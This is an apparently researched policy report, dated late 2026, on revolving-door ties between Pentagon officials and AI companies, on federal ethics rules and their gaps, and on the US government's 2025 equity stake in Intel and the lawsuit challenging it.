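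Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA documents in 2013, responded by telling people never to trust OpenAI or its products, as Roytburg (2024) reported in Fortune. His warning carries most weight for people outside the United States, because the NSA's job is to intercept foreign communications. But a retired general's seat on a company's board does not give his former agency access to users' data, and Snowden's post offered no evidence that this had happened at OpenAI.

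OpenAI's $3.5 million training contract with Nakasone's former command raises the question of a conflict of interest. Poulson found that the contract had brought OpenAI more money than any other federal award on the public record. He asked OpenAI whether it had taken steps to deal with a real or perceived conflict, and the company did not reply. No source shows that Nakasone influenced the award. If Nakasone had no part in it, OpenAI could easily have said so, and without such a statement outsiders have to take that on trust.

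In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had headed safety work at the government's AI Safety Institute, joined the same committee. Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked outsiders to judge the companies by "externally verifiable behavior and results", a standard that would give little weight to who sits on their boards.

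### Dan Driscoll's move to OpenAI

On 2 November 2026, two months after Driscoll left the Pentagon, OpenAI announced that it was hiring him as senior counselor for national security modernization, a new post. He advises the company's leaders and outside partners, particularly American allies, and explains to OpenAI's teams what national-security institutions need. As Army secretary he had overseen nearly a million soldiers and more than 265,000 civilian staff, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI hires former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll for security role*.

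As Army Secretary, Driscoll had promoted cheap drones, cut red tape for the firms that develop them, and replaced custom-built military software with commercial products. The last policy helps OpenAI, but it also helps every other commercial software firm and follows the whole administration's purchasing preferences. Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, said in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026) that the company was continuing a trend of hiring prominent officials to strengthen its relationship and business with the government. Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's work on limits for military use, also came from the Pentagon.

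It is unclear how much access Driscoll brings. He left after months of tension with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth over promotions and the scale of the Pentagon's modernisation, so he may have little influence with the current leadership. But he was a law-school classmate of Vice President JD Vance.

Driscoll's focus on allies may matter more. Trump had sent him to talks with Moscow and Kyiv on ending the war in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI taps former US army secretary Dan Driscoll for national security role* (2026). OpenAI says the appointment builds on Daybreak, its cyber-defence programme, which it has opened to Ukraine. A foreign official who knew Driscoll as the president's envoy could find it hard to treat him as an ordinary adviser to a supplier.

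### Executives in the Army Reserve

Detachment 201, also called the Executive Innovation Corps, brings technology executives into the Army Reserve as part-time advisers. On 13 June 2025 the Army swore in four as lieutenant colonels: Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir; Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising the AI start-up Thinking Machines Lab. Three more joined on 10 June 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026). They came from the internet infrastructure firm Cloudflare, the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures and Facebook's AI research arm, which one of them had co-founded.

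According to Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit* (2026), the officers sign eight-year contracts and serve at least 112 hours a year. They must pass fitness tests and weapons qualification, but take a partly online version of the usual six-week course.

The Army created the unit before deciding what its members would do. A spokesman told Breaking Defense (2025) that they would help with "broader conceptual things like talent management". A month later, Defense One's *‘Innovation Corps’ tech execs are in training, but don’t have assignments yet* (2025) reported that an official still could not name a project and that Army lawyers had not yet decided what counted as a conflict of interest.

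Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, said that by 2026 the first four had helped place software developers in combat units such as the 4th Infantry Division, identify critical munitions supply chains, and adapt self-driving technology to flying and seagoing robots. The Army has published few other details of their work.

The Army has been more specific about the safeguards. In DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026), a spokesman said that members must withdraw from any matter affecting their financial interests, take annual ethics training and file a confidential financial disclosure. Lawyers review each task, and the officers may not take part in choosing suppliers. Miller said that Sankar, for example, could not work on the Army's AI programmes in uniform but had helped with managing talent. The Army also did not give the 2026 recruits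 assignments until it had reviewed their disclosures, which is better than its approach in 2025.

These rules work better when the Army picks a supplier than earlier, when it decides what it needs. An officer who helps write a strategy for autonomous systems can increase demand for his company's products without seeing a bid, and the Army says the first group influenced such strategies. Legal review of each task might catch this, but the public cannot check because the officers' disclosure form, Form 450, is confidential. The War Department does release, on request, the fuller Form 278 reports that its most senior officials file.

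Critics also object to making the executives officers. Stan (2026), in *Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow*, notes that career officers usually need more than a decade to reach lieutenant colonel, the executives' rank. The Iraq veteran and security analyst Shannon Szukala, quoted in El País' *Destacamento 201, la unidad del Ejército de EE UU* (2026), argued that commissioning them instead of hiring them as technical advisers devalues career officers' sacrifice and damages public trust. Ángel Gómez de Ágreda, a Spanish reserve colonel, told the newspaper that a junior rank would have made it hard for the executives to talk directly with commanders. He thought the Army also wanted to show its cooperation with carefully chosen companies.

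Miller defended the uniform on practical grounds, saying that soldiers respond differently to someone who wears it and that these officers can deploy and "get shot at". That may justify rank for an adviser who works inside a combat unit, but it is a weaker reason for brainstorming sessions with generals, which a civilian could attend. The Navy has begun recruiting technology professionals for its own reserve innovation unit, though it is looking for engineers and builders more than senior executives.

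### Ties at Anthropic, Google and xAI

Most of the former officials with ties to Anthropic advise the company rather than help manage it. In 2025 it formed a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council to find uses for AI in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and research. Anthropic said the members would also deepen its partnerships with government. They include the former senators Roy Blunt, a Republican, and Jon Tester, a Democrat, and the former acting defence secretary Patrick Shanahan (CDO Magazine, 2025).

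Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust exists to keep the company to its public mission and chooses some of its directors. One member, Richard Fontaine, runs the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He has worked at the National Security Council and the State Department, and spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon, as Anthropic noted when he joined the trust. The trust later added Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led California's working group on frontier AI models, according to Anthropic. Poulson also reports that Anthropic hired a former Palantir employee, Steve Sloss, to sell to US intelligence agencies.

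The council was about six months old when Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It did not prevent the designation, but it could still have quieter influence on ordinary contracts, on which no defence secretary has taken a public position.

Google's best-known tie of this kind dates from 2016 to 2020, when Eric Schmidt, its former chief executive, chaired the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon. For much of that time he was also a director of Google's parent company, Alphabet. In those years Google won its Project Maven work and then gave it up after its staff objected, despite Schmidt's access to the Pentagon.

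xAI's tie to the Pentagon is through its owner, Elon Musk. In early 2025 he led the government's cost-cutting drive, known as DOGE, while keeping his companies. Gavin Kliger, a computer scientist who worked on DOGE, became the Pentagon's chief data officer on 6 March 2026. The Pentagon said he would work "directly with America's frontier AI labs", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon taps former DOGE official to lead its AI efforts*. Kliger's work on DOGE does not give him a financial interest in xAI, but he now deals with the company and its competitors.

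### Officials who own shares in suppliers

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, owned part of xAI while his department was making agreements with it. IBTimes UK's *Who is Emil Michael?* takes the dates from his ethics filings. In March 2025 he disclosed a stake worth $500,000 to $1 million, held through an entity called KQ Partners. That July the Pentagon chose xAI for a prototype agreement, and on 22 December it signed another agreement to put xAI's technology on GenAI.mil. Michael sold his stake on 9 January 2026 for between $5 million and $25 million.

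Officials report values in broad ranges, so the gain could be as low as $4 million, and the article's headline figure of $24 million is near the top of what is possible. Because xAI was a private company, no public record shows how Michael acquired the stake, who bought it or at what price.

The July award gives little reason for concern, because the Pentagon's AI office did not report to Michael until August. The December agreement gives more. On 18 December the Office of Government Ethics issued him a *certificate of divestiture*, which lets an official who must sell an asset to avoid a conflict of interest postpone the tax on the gain. The department signed with xAI four days later, while he still held the shares.

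He had also been negotiating with Anthropic since at least early December, so for about five weeks he handled a dispute with this supplier while owning part of its competitor.

The Pentagon maintains that Michael followed the rules. He may have withdrawn from the xAI agreement, and a stake in a private company can take time to sell. He had sold his shares before xAI signed its classified-network agreement in February and Hegseth designated Anthropic in March. None of this shows that the shares changed a decision. A published record of the xAI matters he stayed out of would answer most of the remaining questions.

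The other known holdings are smaller or less clearly connected to AI. Michael Obadal, the Army's under secretary, bought between $1,001 and $15,000 of shares in SpaceX, which owns xAI, when the company went public in June 2026 (Levinthal, 2026, *Army leader is personally investing money in this defense contractor*). The Army replied that the holding falls below the legal threshold for a conflict, that Obadal has had no dealings with SpaceX and that he bought the shares through an ordinary brokerage account. SpaceX holds no Army contracts, but Army staff can use xAI's Grok through the Pentagon-wide GenAI.mil.

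Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, bought shares in the spring in two companies that the department pays for services and in a frequent supplier to defence contractors, according to a Washington Sun report relayed by Political Wire's *Top Defense Official Purchased Stock in Defense Firm* (2026). No public evidence links these purchases to a frontier AI company, but her office makes decisions that affect such companies, including the March order to remove Anthropic's products.

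The New Republic's *Pentagon Hires DOGE Stooge to Run AI Efforts Amid Iran War*, a strongly hostile article, says that in an earlier post at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, Kliger held as much as $365,000 of shares in companies the bureau regulated, including Alphabet. It also says that he fired the bureau's lawyers after they told him employees could not hold such shares. It is not public whether he still owns any.

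### Cooling-off periods, recusal and their gaps

Four federal laws are the main rules governing these ties. A *cooling-off period* is a time after leaving office when a former official may not lobby old colleagues. *Recusal* means staying out of a decision because of a personal interest in it.

| Law | What it forbids | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Post-employment law (18 U.S.C. 207) | Representing anyone before the government, for life, on a specific contract the official worked on; for senior officials, contacting their old agency to influence it for one year | Advising a company behind the scenes |
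| Defence policy act for 2018 (section 1045) | Lobbying the Pentagon, for one or two years, by generals, admirals and civilians of equivalent grade | Taking a job or board seat with a supplier |
| Procurement Integrity Act | Taking pay from a contractor for one year after a key role, such as programme manager, on its contract worth over $10 million | Jobs for leaders who set policy but held no such role |
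| Conflict-of-interest law (18 U.S.C. 208) | Taking part in a particular matter that affects one's own finances, including those of a company with which one is negotiating a job | Small shareholdings and very broad policy questions |

These limits restrict former officials' contacts more than their use of what they know. Nakasone retired as a four-star general in early 2024, so his two-year lobbying ban would have ended in early 2026. The ban did not prevent him from sitting on OpenAI's board or explaining to its staff how the military buys technology. Driscoll's restrictions are still in force, but they mainly concern the US government, and much of his new job involves allies.

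The job-negotiation rule matters more in his case. If he and OpenAI discussed a post before he resigned in September, he had to stay out of decisions affecting the company once those talks began. Nothing public shows when they began.

Congress expressly applied the Procurement Integrity Act to other transaction agreements for prototypes. An official who ran the competition for OpenAI's $200 million agreement would therefore face the one-year ban on accepting pay from the company. An Army secretary probably would not, because the Pentagon's AI office handled the award.

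The rules are looser for *special government employees*, outsiders who serve for no more than 130 days in a year. Musk had this status at DOGE, and reserve officers on short training duty generally fall into the same category. They must still recuse themselves from decisions that affect their own finances. But those who serve 60 days a year or less are barred from representing a private company before their department only on specific matters they have worked on. Detachment 201 requires 112 hours, or 14 eight-hour days, so a member who serves the minimum can advise the Army on one subject while selling it products on another as an executive.

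The law also allows an official to take part in a matter involving a listed company if the official's shares in the affected companies are worth $15,000 or less. Dylan Hedtler-Gaudette of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Levinthal that only a broad ban on officials owning and trading shares would work. The Stop Insider Trading Act now before Congress would restrict only lawmakers. The conflict-of-interest law does not cover the president, whose investments include Nvidia shares.

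### Whether such ties change who wins contracts

OpenAI and Anthropic have hired a few well-known former officials, but the traditional arms industry hires former officials on a far larger scale. GAO reported in 2021 that 14 of the largest defence contractors had employed about 1,700 recently departed senior and acquisition officials in 2019, or roughly 120 each. The comparison is imperfect because GAO counted everyone in those categories, while the AI companies' hires are known mostly from press releases about the famous ones. The Pentagon also has only a handful of frontier suppliers, so an advantage in dealing with it could matter more.

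Research on other industries gives some reason for concern about such ties. Goldman, Rocholl and So, in *Politically Connected Boards of Directors and the Allocation of Procurement Contracts* (2013), studied large American companies around the 1994 election, when Republicans took control of Congress. Companies with directors connected to Republicans then won more federal contract money, while those with directors connected to Democrats won less. Luechinger and Moser, in *The Value of the Revolving Door* (2014), found that companies' share prices rose when the Pentagon appointed their people and when they hired former defence officials. Share prices reflect investors' expectations, which may differ from what officials did. Neither study covers frontier AI companies.

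Skill would produce some of these results, though people usually attribute them to favouritism. A company that understands the Army's needs writes better bids, and its products may suit soldiers better. Taxpayers benefit from this, but they lose if officials write requirements around a friend's product or are lenient with a supplier that might employ them later.

The case for these appointments on grounds of expertise is strongest when the knowledge is scarce and the adviser has nothing to sell, as when a former NSA director helps secure model weights or an engineer helps soldiers write software. It is weakest when an adviser recommends what the military should buy and profits when it buys more. Detachment 201 includes both kinds of work. A public list of each member's assignments and recusals would let outsiders see which kind each member does without disclosing anyone's private finances.

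## The US government's stake in Intel

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about a tenth of the chip maker Intel, the largest beneficiary of its CHIPS Act subsidies. Federal law limits the shares an individual official may own while making decisions about a company, but it sets no such limit on the government. The Commerce Department holds the Intel shares, which are the biggest part of a government portfolio that now covers 41 companies, by a Cato Institute count reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

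### Intel's losses and its unpaid grants

Intel was the world's largest chip manufacturer for decades, but it lost the smartphone market and then largely missed the AI boom. It lost about $19 billion in 2024. Its recovery plan depended on building a *foundry* business, which manufactures chips that other companies design, and this required an enormous investment in factories.

In November 2024 Intel and the Commerce Department signed a CHIPS Act agreement for up to $7.9 billion towards factories in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon, payable as Intel reached agreed milestones. Two months earlier Intel had also won a place in Secure Enclave, a programme funded by the CHIPS Act to make chips in a special facility for the Pentagon and US intelligence agencies, including for classified projects. The terms of that award are confidential.

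Much of this history appears in *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (Paisner, 2026), a lawsuit by Intel shareholder Richard Paisner, whose lawyers obtained internal company documents before suing. The complaint describes how a secure grant became uncertain. In December 2024, Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, called the factory agreement "ironclad". In March 2025, President Trump told Congress to get rid of the CHIPS Act, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signalled that he might withhold promised grants. Intel then warned investors that it did not know when the government would pay.

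By late June 2025 Intel had received $2.2 billion of the factory money and had asked for another $850 million that it had earned but not been paid. The remaining $4.8 billion or so still depended on Intel meeting milestones, which matters to the later argument over what the company got for its shares.

### From a call to resign to a share agreement

On 5 August 2025 Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, wrote to Intel's chairman about Lip-Bu Tan, who had become chief executive in March. Cotton wrote that Tan reportedly controlled dozens of Chinese companies and had a stake in hundreds of Chinese manufacturing and chip firms, at least eight of them with reported ties to the Chinese military (Fortune, 2025). Two days later Trump posted that Tan was "highly CONFLICTED" and must resign immediately. Tan told staff that he had the board's full backing and had contacted the White House to correct "misinformation",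 according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel CEO Says Has Board Support as Trump Calls for Resignation* (2025).

Tan met Trump, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent at the White House on 11 August, and Trump praised him publicly afterwards. Trump later said he had proposed at the meeting that the United States "should be given 10% of Intel", and that Tan had replied, "I would consider that." In another account, Trump said Tan "walked in wanting to keep his job" and ended up giving the country $10 billion. Paisner concludes that the two men made the deal that day and that the board's later approval was "window dressing".

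The papers unsealed in Paisner's lawsuit in November 2026 complicate this claim. According to *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give*, a Los Angeles Times opinion column based on the papers, Tan did not mention a share deal when he reported to the board on 14 August. Either Trump exaggerated what Tan had agreed to, or Tan did not tell his directors. The first explanation is at least as likely, because Trump's accounts are boasts made after the event.

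The pressure on the board is better documented. On Monday 18 August a Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, telephoned Zinsner. According to Intel's notes of the call, Shapiro warned him against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" and said the president expected to announce the deal on Friday. Stan (2026), in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*, relays these notes from WIRED, along with a summary sent to Intel's directors. According to the summary, Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse but said that refusing would have consequences he could not predict. He also told Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers.

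These notes give only Intel's account, and the Commerce Department did not respond when WIRED asked about them. But Intel wrote them before anyone had sued, and its lawyers now argue that the board negotiated freely, so the company had no obvious reason to invent a threat.

Two days after the call, the Commerce Department sent formal terms. The board's minutes for 20 August described the economic terms as not "attractive to the company" in their current form, and the directors wanted to renegotiate. They approved a deal on 22 August, and Intel announced it the same day.

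It is uncertain how much the terms changed in those two days. Intel's lawyers say the board won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. The Los Angeles Times column unintentionally lends this some support. It says the proposal of 20 August included warrants for a further 9.9 per cent of Intel's shares, while the signed agreement contains a warrant for 4.9 per cent. The column may have the wrong number, but if it is right, the board roughly halved the warrant in two days, and Shapiro's warning was partly a bluff.

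On the day of Shapiro's call, Intel (2025) announced that the Japanese investment group SoftBank would buy $2 billion of its shares. This was new cash from an investor that owed Intel nothing, but it was much less than the $5.7 billion in factory grants Intel was waiting for.

### The price of the shares

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a report that listed companies must file after major events, gives the exact terms of the agreement. The government agreed to pay $8.87 billion, made up of $5.695 billion in outstanding factory grants and $3.175 billion for Secure Enclave. In return, Intel agreed to issue up to 433,323,000 shares. That works out to $20.47 a share, the price Intel (2025) announced.

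The market price at the time was about $25, so the government seemed to be buying at a discount. Fortune (2025) put its immediate paper gain at $1.9 billion. The discount disappears if the price includes the $2.2 billion Intel had already received, which brings the total to about $11.1 billion, or roughly $25.50 a share. But that $2.2 billion came under a contract that did not require Intel to give up shares, so it is hard to count as part of the price. Trump posted, "I PAID ZERO FOR INTEL". He was right that the deal used no money beyond what the government had already awarded.

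At the closing on 27 August, Intel received the full $5.695 billion and issued the government 274.6 million shares, which works out at $20.74 each. It placed the other 158.7 million in escrow with a third party, which releases them to the government at $20 each as the government makes the Secure Enclave payments.

Under an unusual clause, if some of that money has not arrived when the payment period ends, the government gets half of the shares left in escrow for nothing and Intel cancels the rest, whatever the reason for the shortfall. If the government paid none of the Secure Enclave money, it would still get 79.4 million shares, worth about $2 billion at the August 2025 price. If it paid in full, it would spend $3.2 billion on shares worth about $4 billion, a gain of only $0.8 billion. At any share price below $40, the government would make more money by not paying. It was unlikely to withhold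 payment, because it had promised to pay on the programme's terms and the Pentagon wanted the chips, but the clause gave Intel little protection if it did.

The warrant covers up to 240,516,150 more shares at $20 each. The government can use it only if Intel stops owning at least 51 per cent of its foundry business, and it expires five years after the closing. It is meant to discourage Intel from selling the factories. The deterrent grows with Intel's share price, because the government's gain would come at the expense of other shareholders. That gain would have been about $1.2 billion at $25 a share, and would be about $10.2 billion at the price on 1 December 2026.

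Intel gained looser grant conditions as well as money, according to its later *Form 8-K* (2025) on the closing. The Commerce Department dropped the requirements that Intel reach project milestones, share part of the cash that the subsidised projects earned above set thresholds, and follow workforce policies beyond its legal obligations. Intel still may not spend the grants on dividends or buying back its own shares, and limits remain on expanding production in certain foreign countries and on joint research with certain foreign organisations.

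The deal drew criticism from opposite directions. Paisner argues that Intel gave away its shares for nothing. A letter to Lutnick published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025) objected that the president had given billions to a failing company with "no meaningful strings attached". Both complaints have some basis, because the administration gave up conditions on how Intel used the money in return for a share of whatever Intel earned.

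The change also meant that Intel lost a reduction in future operating costs it had counted on, because money paid for shares does not lower those costs as grants would have. Intel warned investors that other governments or agencies might now try to turn their grants into shares too.

### What the stake has been worth

| Date | Price per share | Value of 433.3 million shares |
|---|---|---|
| 22 August 2025, agreed price | $20.47 | $8.9 billion |
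| 22 August 2025, market price | About $25 | About $11 billion |
| 30 June 2026, peak | $142.35 | $61.7 billion |
| 1 December 2026 | $62.54 | $27.1 billion |

A Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint put the stake at roughly $41 billion after a sharp selloff from its peak. At the June and December share prices reported by the Los Angeles Times, the stake lost 56 per cent of its value in the five months to 1 December, but was still worth about three times what the government had agreed to pay. These totals include the shares in escrow. The 274.6 million shares that Intel issued at the closing were worth $17.2 billion alone.

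The gain is the administration's best argument that the deal served taxpayers, since a grant would have given them no direct return on Intel's recovery except the share of project cash. Trump told Fortune in May 2026 that he should have asked for more than 10 per cent, according to NDTV's *Trump Says US Should Have Taken Bigger Stake In Intel During Talks*. But the gain is unrealised, and the government cannot easily collect it. Under the agreement, the government could not sell for a year, and may now sell only through offerings that banks spread among many buyers. Selling 433 million shares would also push the price down.

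A rising share price does not show that the government's stake caused Intel's recovery. The early release of $5.7 billion helped, but the same money would have helped as a grant. Government ownership also did not prevent Intel's shares from falling since June, when technology shares dropped.

The government's percentage has also shrunk. Intel's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists 5,026 million shares outstanding in April 2026, so the government's 433.3 million shares came to about 8.6 per cent, down from 9.9. A large sale of new shares in August 2026 reduced the percentage further.

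### Formal rights and informal pressure

After the deal, Trump posted that the United States "fully owns and controls 10% of INTEL", according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Team’s Secret Ultimatum Exposed in Court*. Earlier that week, when CNBC asked whether the stake would bring a governance role, Lutnick answered "No, no, no, no, no", according to Gizmodo.

The signed terms are much closer to Lutnick's description. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the stake would make the government Intel's largest investor but would not give it a board seat. Intel called the stake "passive ownership" with no right to company information, according to Ars Technica's *Intel details everything that could go wrong with US taking a 10%*.

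The Commerce Department must also vote its shares as the board recommends. If an investor tried to replace Intel's directors, the government would have to support the existing ones. It does not have to vote in a way that breaks the law, and it may vote as it likes on three kinds of proposal:

- an action by Intel that would break the share agreement or the warrant;
- a move to end, undo or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the US government;
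- anything that would seriously impair Intel's ability to meet its obligations under the deal.

The exception for Intel's relationship with the government is the widest. It clearly covers an attempt to cancel the deal. Officials might also argue that it covers a merger with a foreign company, even one Intel's board supported, if they thought the merger would damage Intel's work for the Pentagon. The agreement leaves room for dispute over how serious the harm must be.

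On most questions, though, the arrangement increases the power of Intel's directors more than the government's, because the directors can now count on nearly a tenth of the votes. Paisner argues that they should have given the government non-voting shares, and that they took a benefit for themselves that no other shareholder received. Intel disputes that the arrangement was improper, but told investors that it would reduce other shareholders' influence over the choice of directors.

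Informal influence is harder to trace. In August 2026, Tan called Lutnick before announcing a $15 billion sale of new shares, and Lutnick approved, according to Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel’s stock sale* (2026). The government chose not to buy any of the new shares, and Intel raised the sale to $20 billion. The terms Intel has published give Lutnick no veto over a share sale. A chief executive might well call any large investor before such a sale, so the call is evidence of consultation, not control. But Lutnick also runs the department that pays chip subsidies and administers export controls, so an objection from him would worry Intel far more than one from a fund manager.

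Intel warned investors at the start that the government's stake, combined with the government's power over laws and regulations that affect the company, might "substantially limit" the deals it could pursue.

The strongest evidence of state pressure comes from before the government owned any shares. In the summer of 2025 it could delay Intel's grants and attack its chief executive in public. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the result "straight-up coercion" and argued that companies in this position start making decisions on political grounds. His description fits how the government obtained the stake, but it fits the formal terms less well, because a government seeking to run Intel would hardly have promised to vote with the board. The case is therefore mixed evidence for the theory of soft nationalisation. Officials used the government's role as Intel's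 funder to make the state an owner, but then accepted fewer rights than a private investor of that size would normally have.

### The dispute over legal authority

Paisner sued Intel's directors, Lutnick and the Commerce Department on 5 March 2026 in the Delaware Court of Chancery, which specialises in company law. He wants the court to cancel the government's shares. The lawsuit is *derivative*, meaning that a shareholder sues on the company's behalf because its directors will not. In April the department moved the case to federal court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). On 21 May the department and Intel asked Judge Richard Andrews to dismiss it, according to the docket in Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026). Stan gives 10 December 2026 as the hearing date.

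The central legal question is whether the government may exchange CHIPS Act grants for shares. Paisner argues that Congress created a fund for grants and loan guarantees without mentioning ownership. In his view, an agency can become part owner of a listed company only if the law authorises it, and neither the CHIPS Act nor any other law does so. The government also took stakes in hundreds of banks during the 2008 financial crisis, under a programme that Congress had authorised.

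According to the Los Angeles Times, the Commerce Department argues that broader wording in the act lets it "enter into ... transactions as may be necessary", including payments whose form the act does not specify. Intel also maintains that the deal is legal, and says it benefits from an agreement that "aligns the U.S. government with Intel".

The department's wording plainly gives it some freedom over how it pays, but it is less clear that this includes a power to demand shares in return. The 2024 agreement, which already required Intel to give up part of the cash from successful projects, gives the government's position some support. If that condition was lawful, the act does not forbid taxpayers from getting a return. Paisner's best answer would be that the condition applied only to the projects the government had funded, while shares are a claim on the whole company.

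Intel told investors in August 2025 that a court, Congress or the executive branch might find the transactions "unauthorized, void or voidable". Paisner treats this as an acknowledgement that the deal's legality was questionable. The disclosure is weaker evidence than Paisner suggests, because companies routinely warn investors about risks they think they can defend against.

Paisner also argues that the contract fails for lack of *consideration*, something of value that each side must give, because the government only promised to pay money that Intel had already earned or had a right to receive. The argument looks strong for Secure Enclave, where the government agreed to make the payments it had already awarded, on the existing terms. It is weaker for the factory grants, because most of that money still depended on milestones, and Tan had announced in July 2025 that Intel was slowing construction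 in Ohio. Under the old agreement, missing a completion deadline would have let the department withhold funds or end part of the award. Cash in August 2025 without those conditions was therefore worth more to Intel than a promise of the same sum later.

The other claims concern the directors. Paisner says that they feared public attacks like the one on Tan and so could not judge the deal independently, and that the minutes don't show them asking whether the government had authority to take the shares. He also says their law firm, Skadden, had a conflict of interest. Skadden had pledged $100 million in free legal work in a deal with the White House nearly five months earlier, as Bloomberg Law's *Skadden Steers Intel in Deal With Trump to Boost Chipmaker* (2025) confirms. The pledge is a fair reason to ask why Intel chose the firm, but it does not show that Skadden gave bad advice, and privilege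 may keep that advice confidential.

A shareholder who sues on a company's behalf must usually ask the board to act first, or show that asking would be pointless. Paisner did not ask, arguing that most of the current directors had approved the deal and had already defended it. If the judge rejects that argument, he could dismiss the claims without deciding whether the CHIPS Act allows the government to own the shares. If Paisner wins outright, taxpayers could lose a stake worth $27.1 billion at the December price, and the court would probably have to decide what happens to the $5.7 billion that Intel received for part of it.

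### Intel's place in the AI industry

Lutnick presented the deal as part of the administration's effort to reinforce American "dominance in artificial intelligence". Intel was a small part of that industry on the day the deal was announced, with a market value of about $108 billion against Nvidia's $4.3 trillion, according to Fortune. The frontier AI companies mostly use Nvidia's processors, and the government's one-tenth stake in Intel gave it no say over those processors or over any AI model. Trump has since raised the idea of a government stake in Nvidia.

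Intel matters to AI mainly as a manufacturer. Nvidia designs its chips but relies on foundries to make them, such as Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world leader in advanced chips. A crisis over Taiwan could therefore interrupt the supply of processors that American AI depends on. An American foundry able to make comparable chips would reduce that danger, which explains why the warrant protects only Intel's foundry. The benefit depends on Intel making chips that AI companies want to buy, which the government's shareholding does not ensure.

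Demand has improved since the deal. Intel (2026) reported second-quarter revenue of $16.1 billion, up 25 per cent from a year earlier. Tan attributed the opportunity to AI, which needs Intel's standard processors as well as custom chips, packaging (assembling several chips into one unit) and foundry work. Semafor reported that the August share sale would pay for AI projects, including the delayed Ohio factory.

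The government's stake in Intel would be connected more directly to the frontier AI companies if Elon Musk became an Intel customer. Musk said he might rely on Intel for chips in "Terafab", a planned $119 billion project, according to NDTV. His company SpaceX owns xAI, whose Grok models the Pentagon uses. If the project goes ahead with Intel, the government will be buying AI from one Musk business while owning part of a supplier to his chip project. Both sides would then have a financial reason to stay on good terms, although neither would gain formal control over the other.

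The Commerce Department has a more immediate conflict of interest, because it owns shares in Intel while administering export controls on chips, including those of Intel's competitors. Tariffs raise a similar problem. Trump told Fortune that, had he been in office earlier, he would have put tariffs on imported chips such as TSMC's to protect Intel. He could have favoured such tariffs without the shares, because he has long wanted to protect American manufacturing. But a tariff that helped Intel would now also increase the value of a government investment, making it harder for outsiders to tell why it was imposed.

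The government's stake also matters to Intel's foreign customers. Sales outside the United States made up 76 per cent of Intel's revenue in 2024, and Intel warned that government ownership could expose it to other countries' laws on foreign subsidies. Foreign companies that use Intel's foundry must also give Intel confidential chip designs. The share agreement offers some protection because it gives the Commerce Department no information rights, and so no access to those designs, but it would not stop the US government from using its other legal powers to demand them.

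## Government stakes in other chip firms and proposals for AI companies

Intel accounts for most of the value of the government's shareholdings, but the Commerce Department has kept adding to them. It now asks for shares from companies to which it offers new chip-research money. These stakes are much smaller than the one in Intel, and many exist only as *letters of intent*, which set out terms the two sides expect to sign later. Officials have also discussed taking shares in Nvidia and in companies that build AI models, but have announced no such deal.

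### The chip firms after Intel

xLight is developing a new light source for the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. In December 2025 the government announced a preliminary agreement to invest $150 million in the company, and the two sides completed the deal in June 2026, according to Mint. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) lists two more completed research awards that bring the government shares. SandboxAQ gets $500 million to search for new chip-making materials with AI, and I-Pulse gets $250 million to develop chips for harsh environments.

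Most of the other deals began as letters of intent. In May the department signed nine with companies working on quantum computers, which use the physics of very small particles to solve problems that ordinary computers handle badly. These included $1 billion for IBM and $375 million for the chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries, according to Manufacturing Dive. On 29 July the Department of Commerce (2026) announced seven more, worth up to $874 million, and said it would check further before making any final award. Four more, worth up to $389 million, followed on 22 October, according to CNA's *US to award $389 million in R&D funds for power semiconductors*.

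| Announced | Companies | Federal money | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 to June 2026 | xLight, SandboxAQ, I-Pulse | $900 million | Final awards |
| May 2026 | Nine quantum companies, including IBM and GlobalFoundries | $2.01 billion | GlobalFoundries' award final in September; most of the others still open in October |
| July 2026 | GlobalFoundries, Kepler, Multibeam, Extropic, Thintronics, OBSIDIA, Aeluma | Up to $874 million | Letters of intent |
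| October 2026 | Helion, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, Vertical Semiconductor, Sibelco | Up to $389 million | Letters of intent |

These offers total about $4.2 billion, of which public notices confirm about $1.3 billion as final. Press reports often do not distinguish offers from final awards. In October, a Reuters story carried by CNA said the department had "awarded 19 R&D grants" to chip firms, a total that matches the three final awards plus the nine letters of May and the seven of July.

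Several of the July projects directly concern AI hardware. GlobalFoundries would receive up to $300 million to place optical connections beside AI processors, and Kepler up to $245 million for a new kind of AI memory. GlobalFoundries' separate quantum award became final on 8 September, when the Department of Commerce (2026) announced the signing. On 14 October the department also redirected up to $955 million of the company's older factory subsidy towards other products, according to ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Plans $389M CHIPS R&D Awards for Power Chips*.

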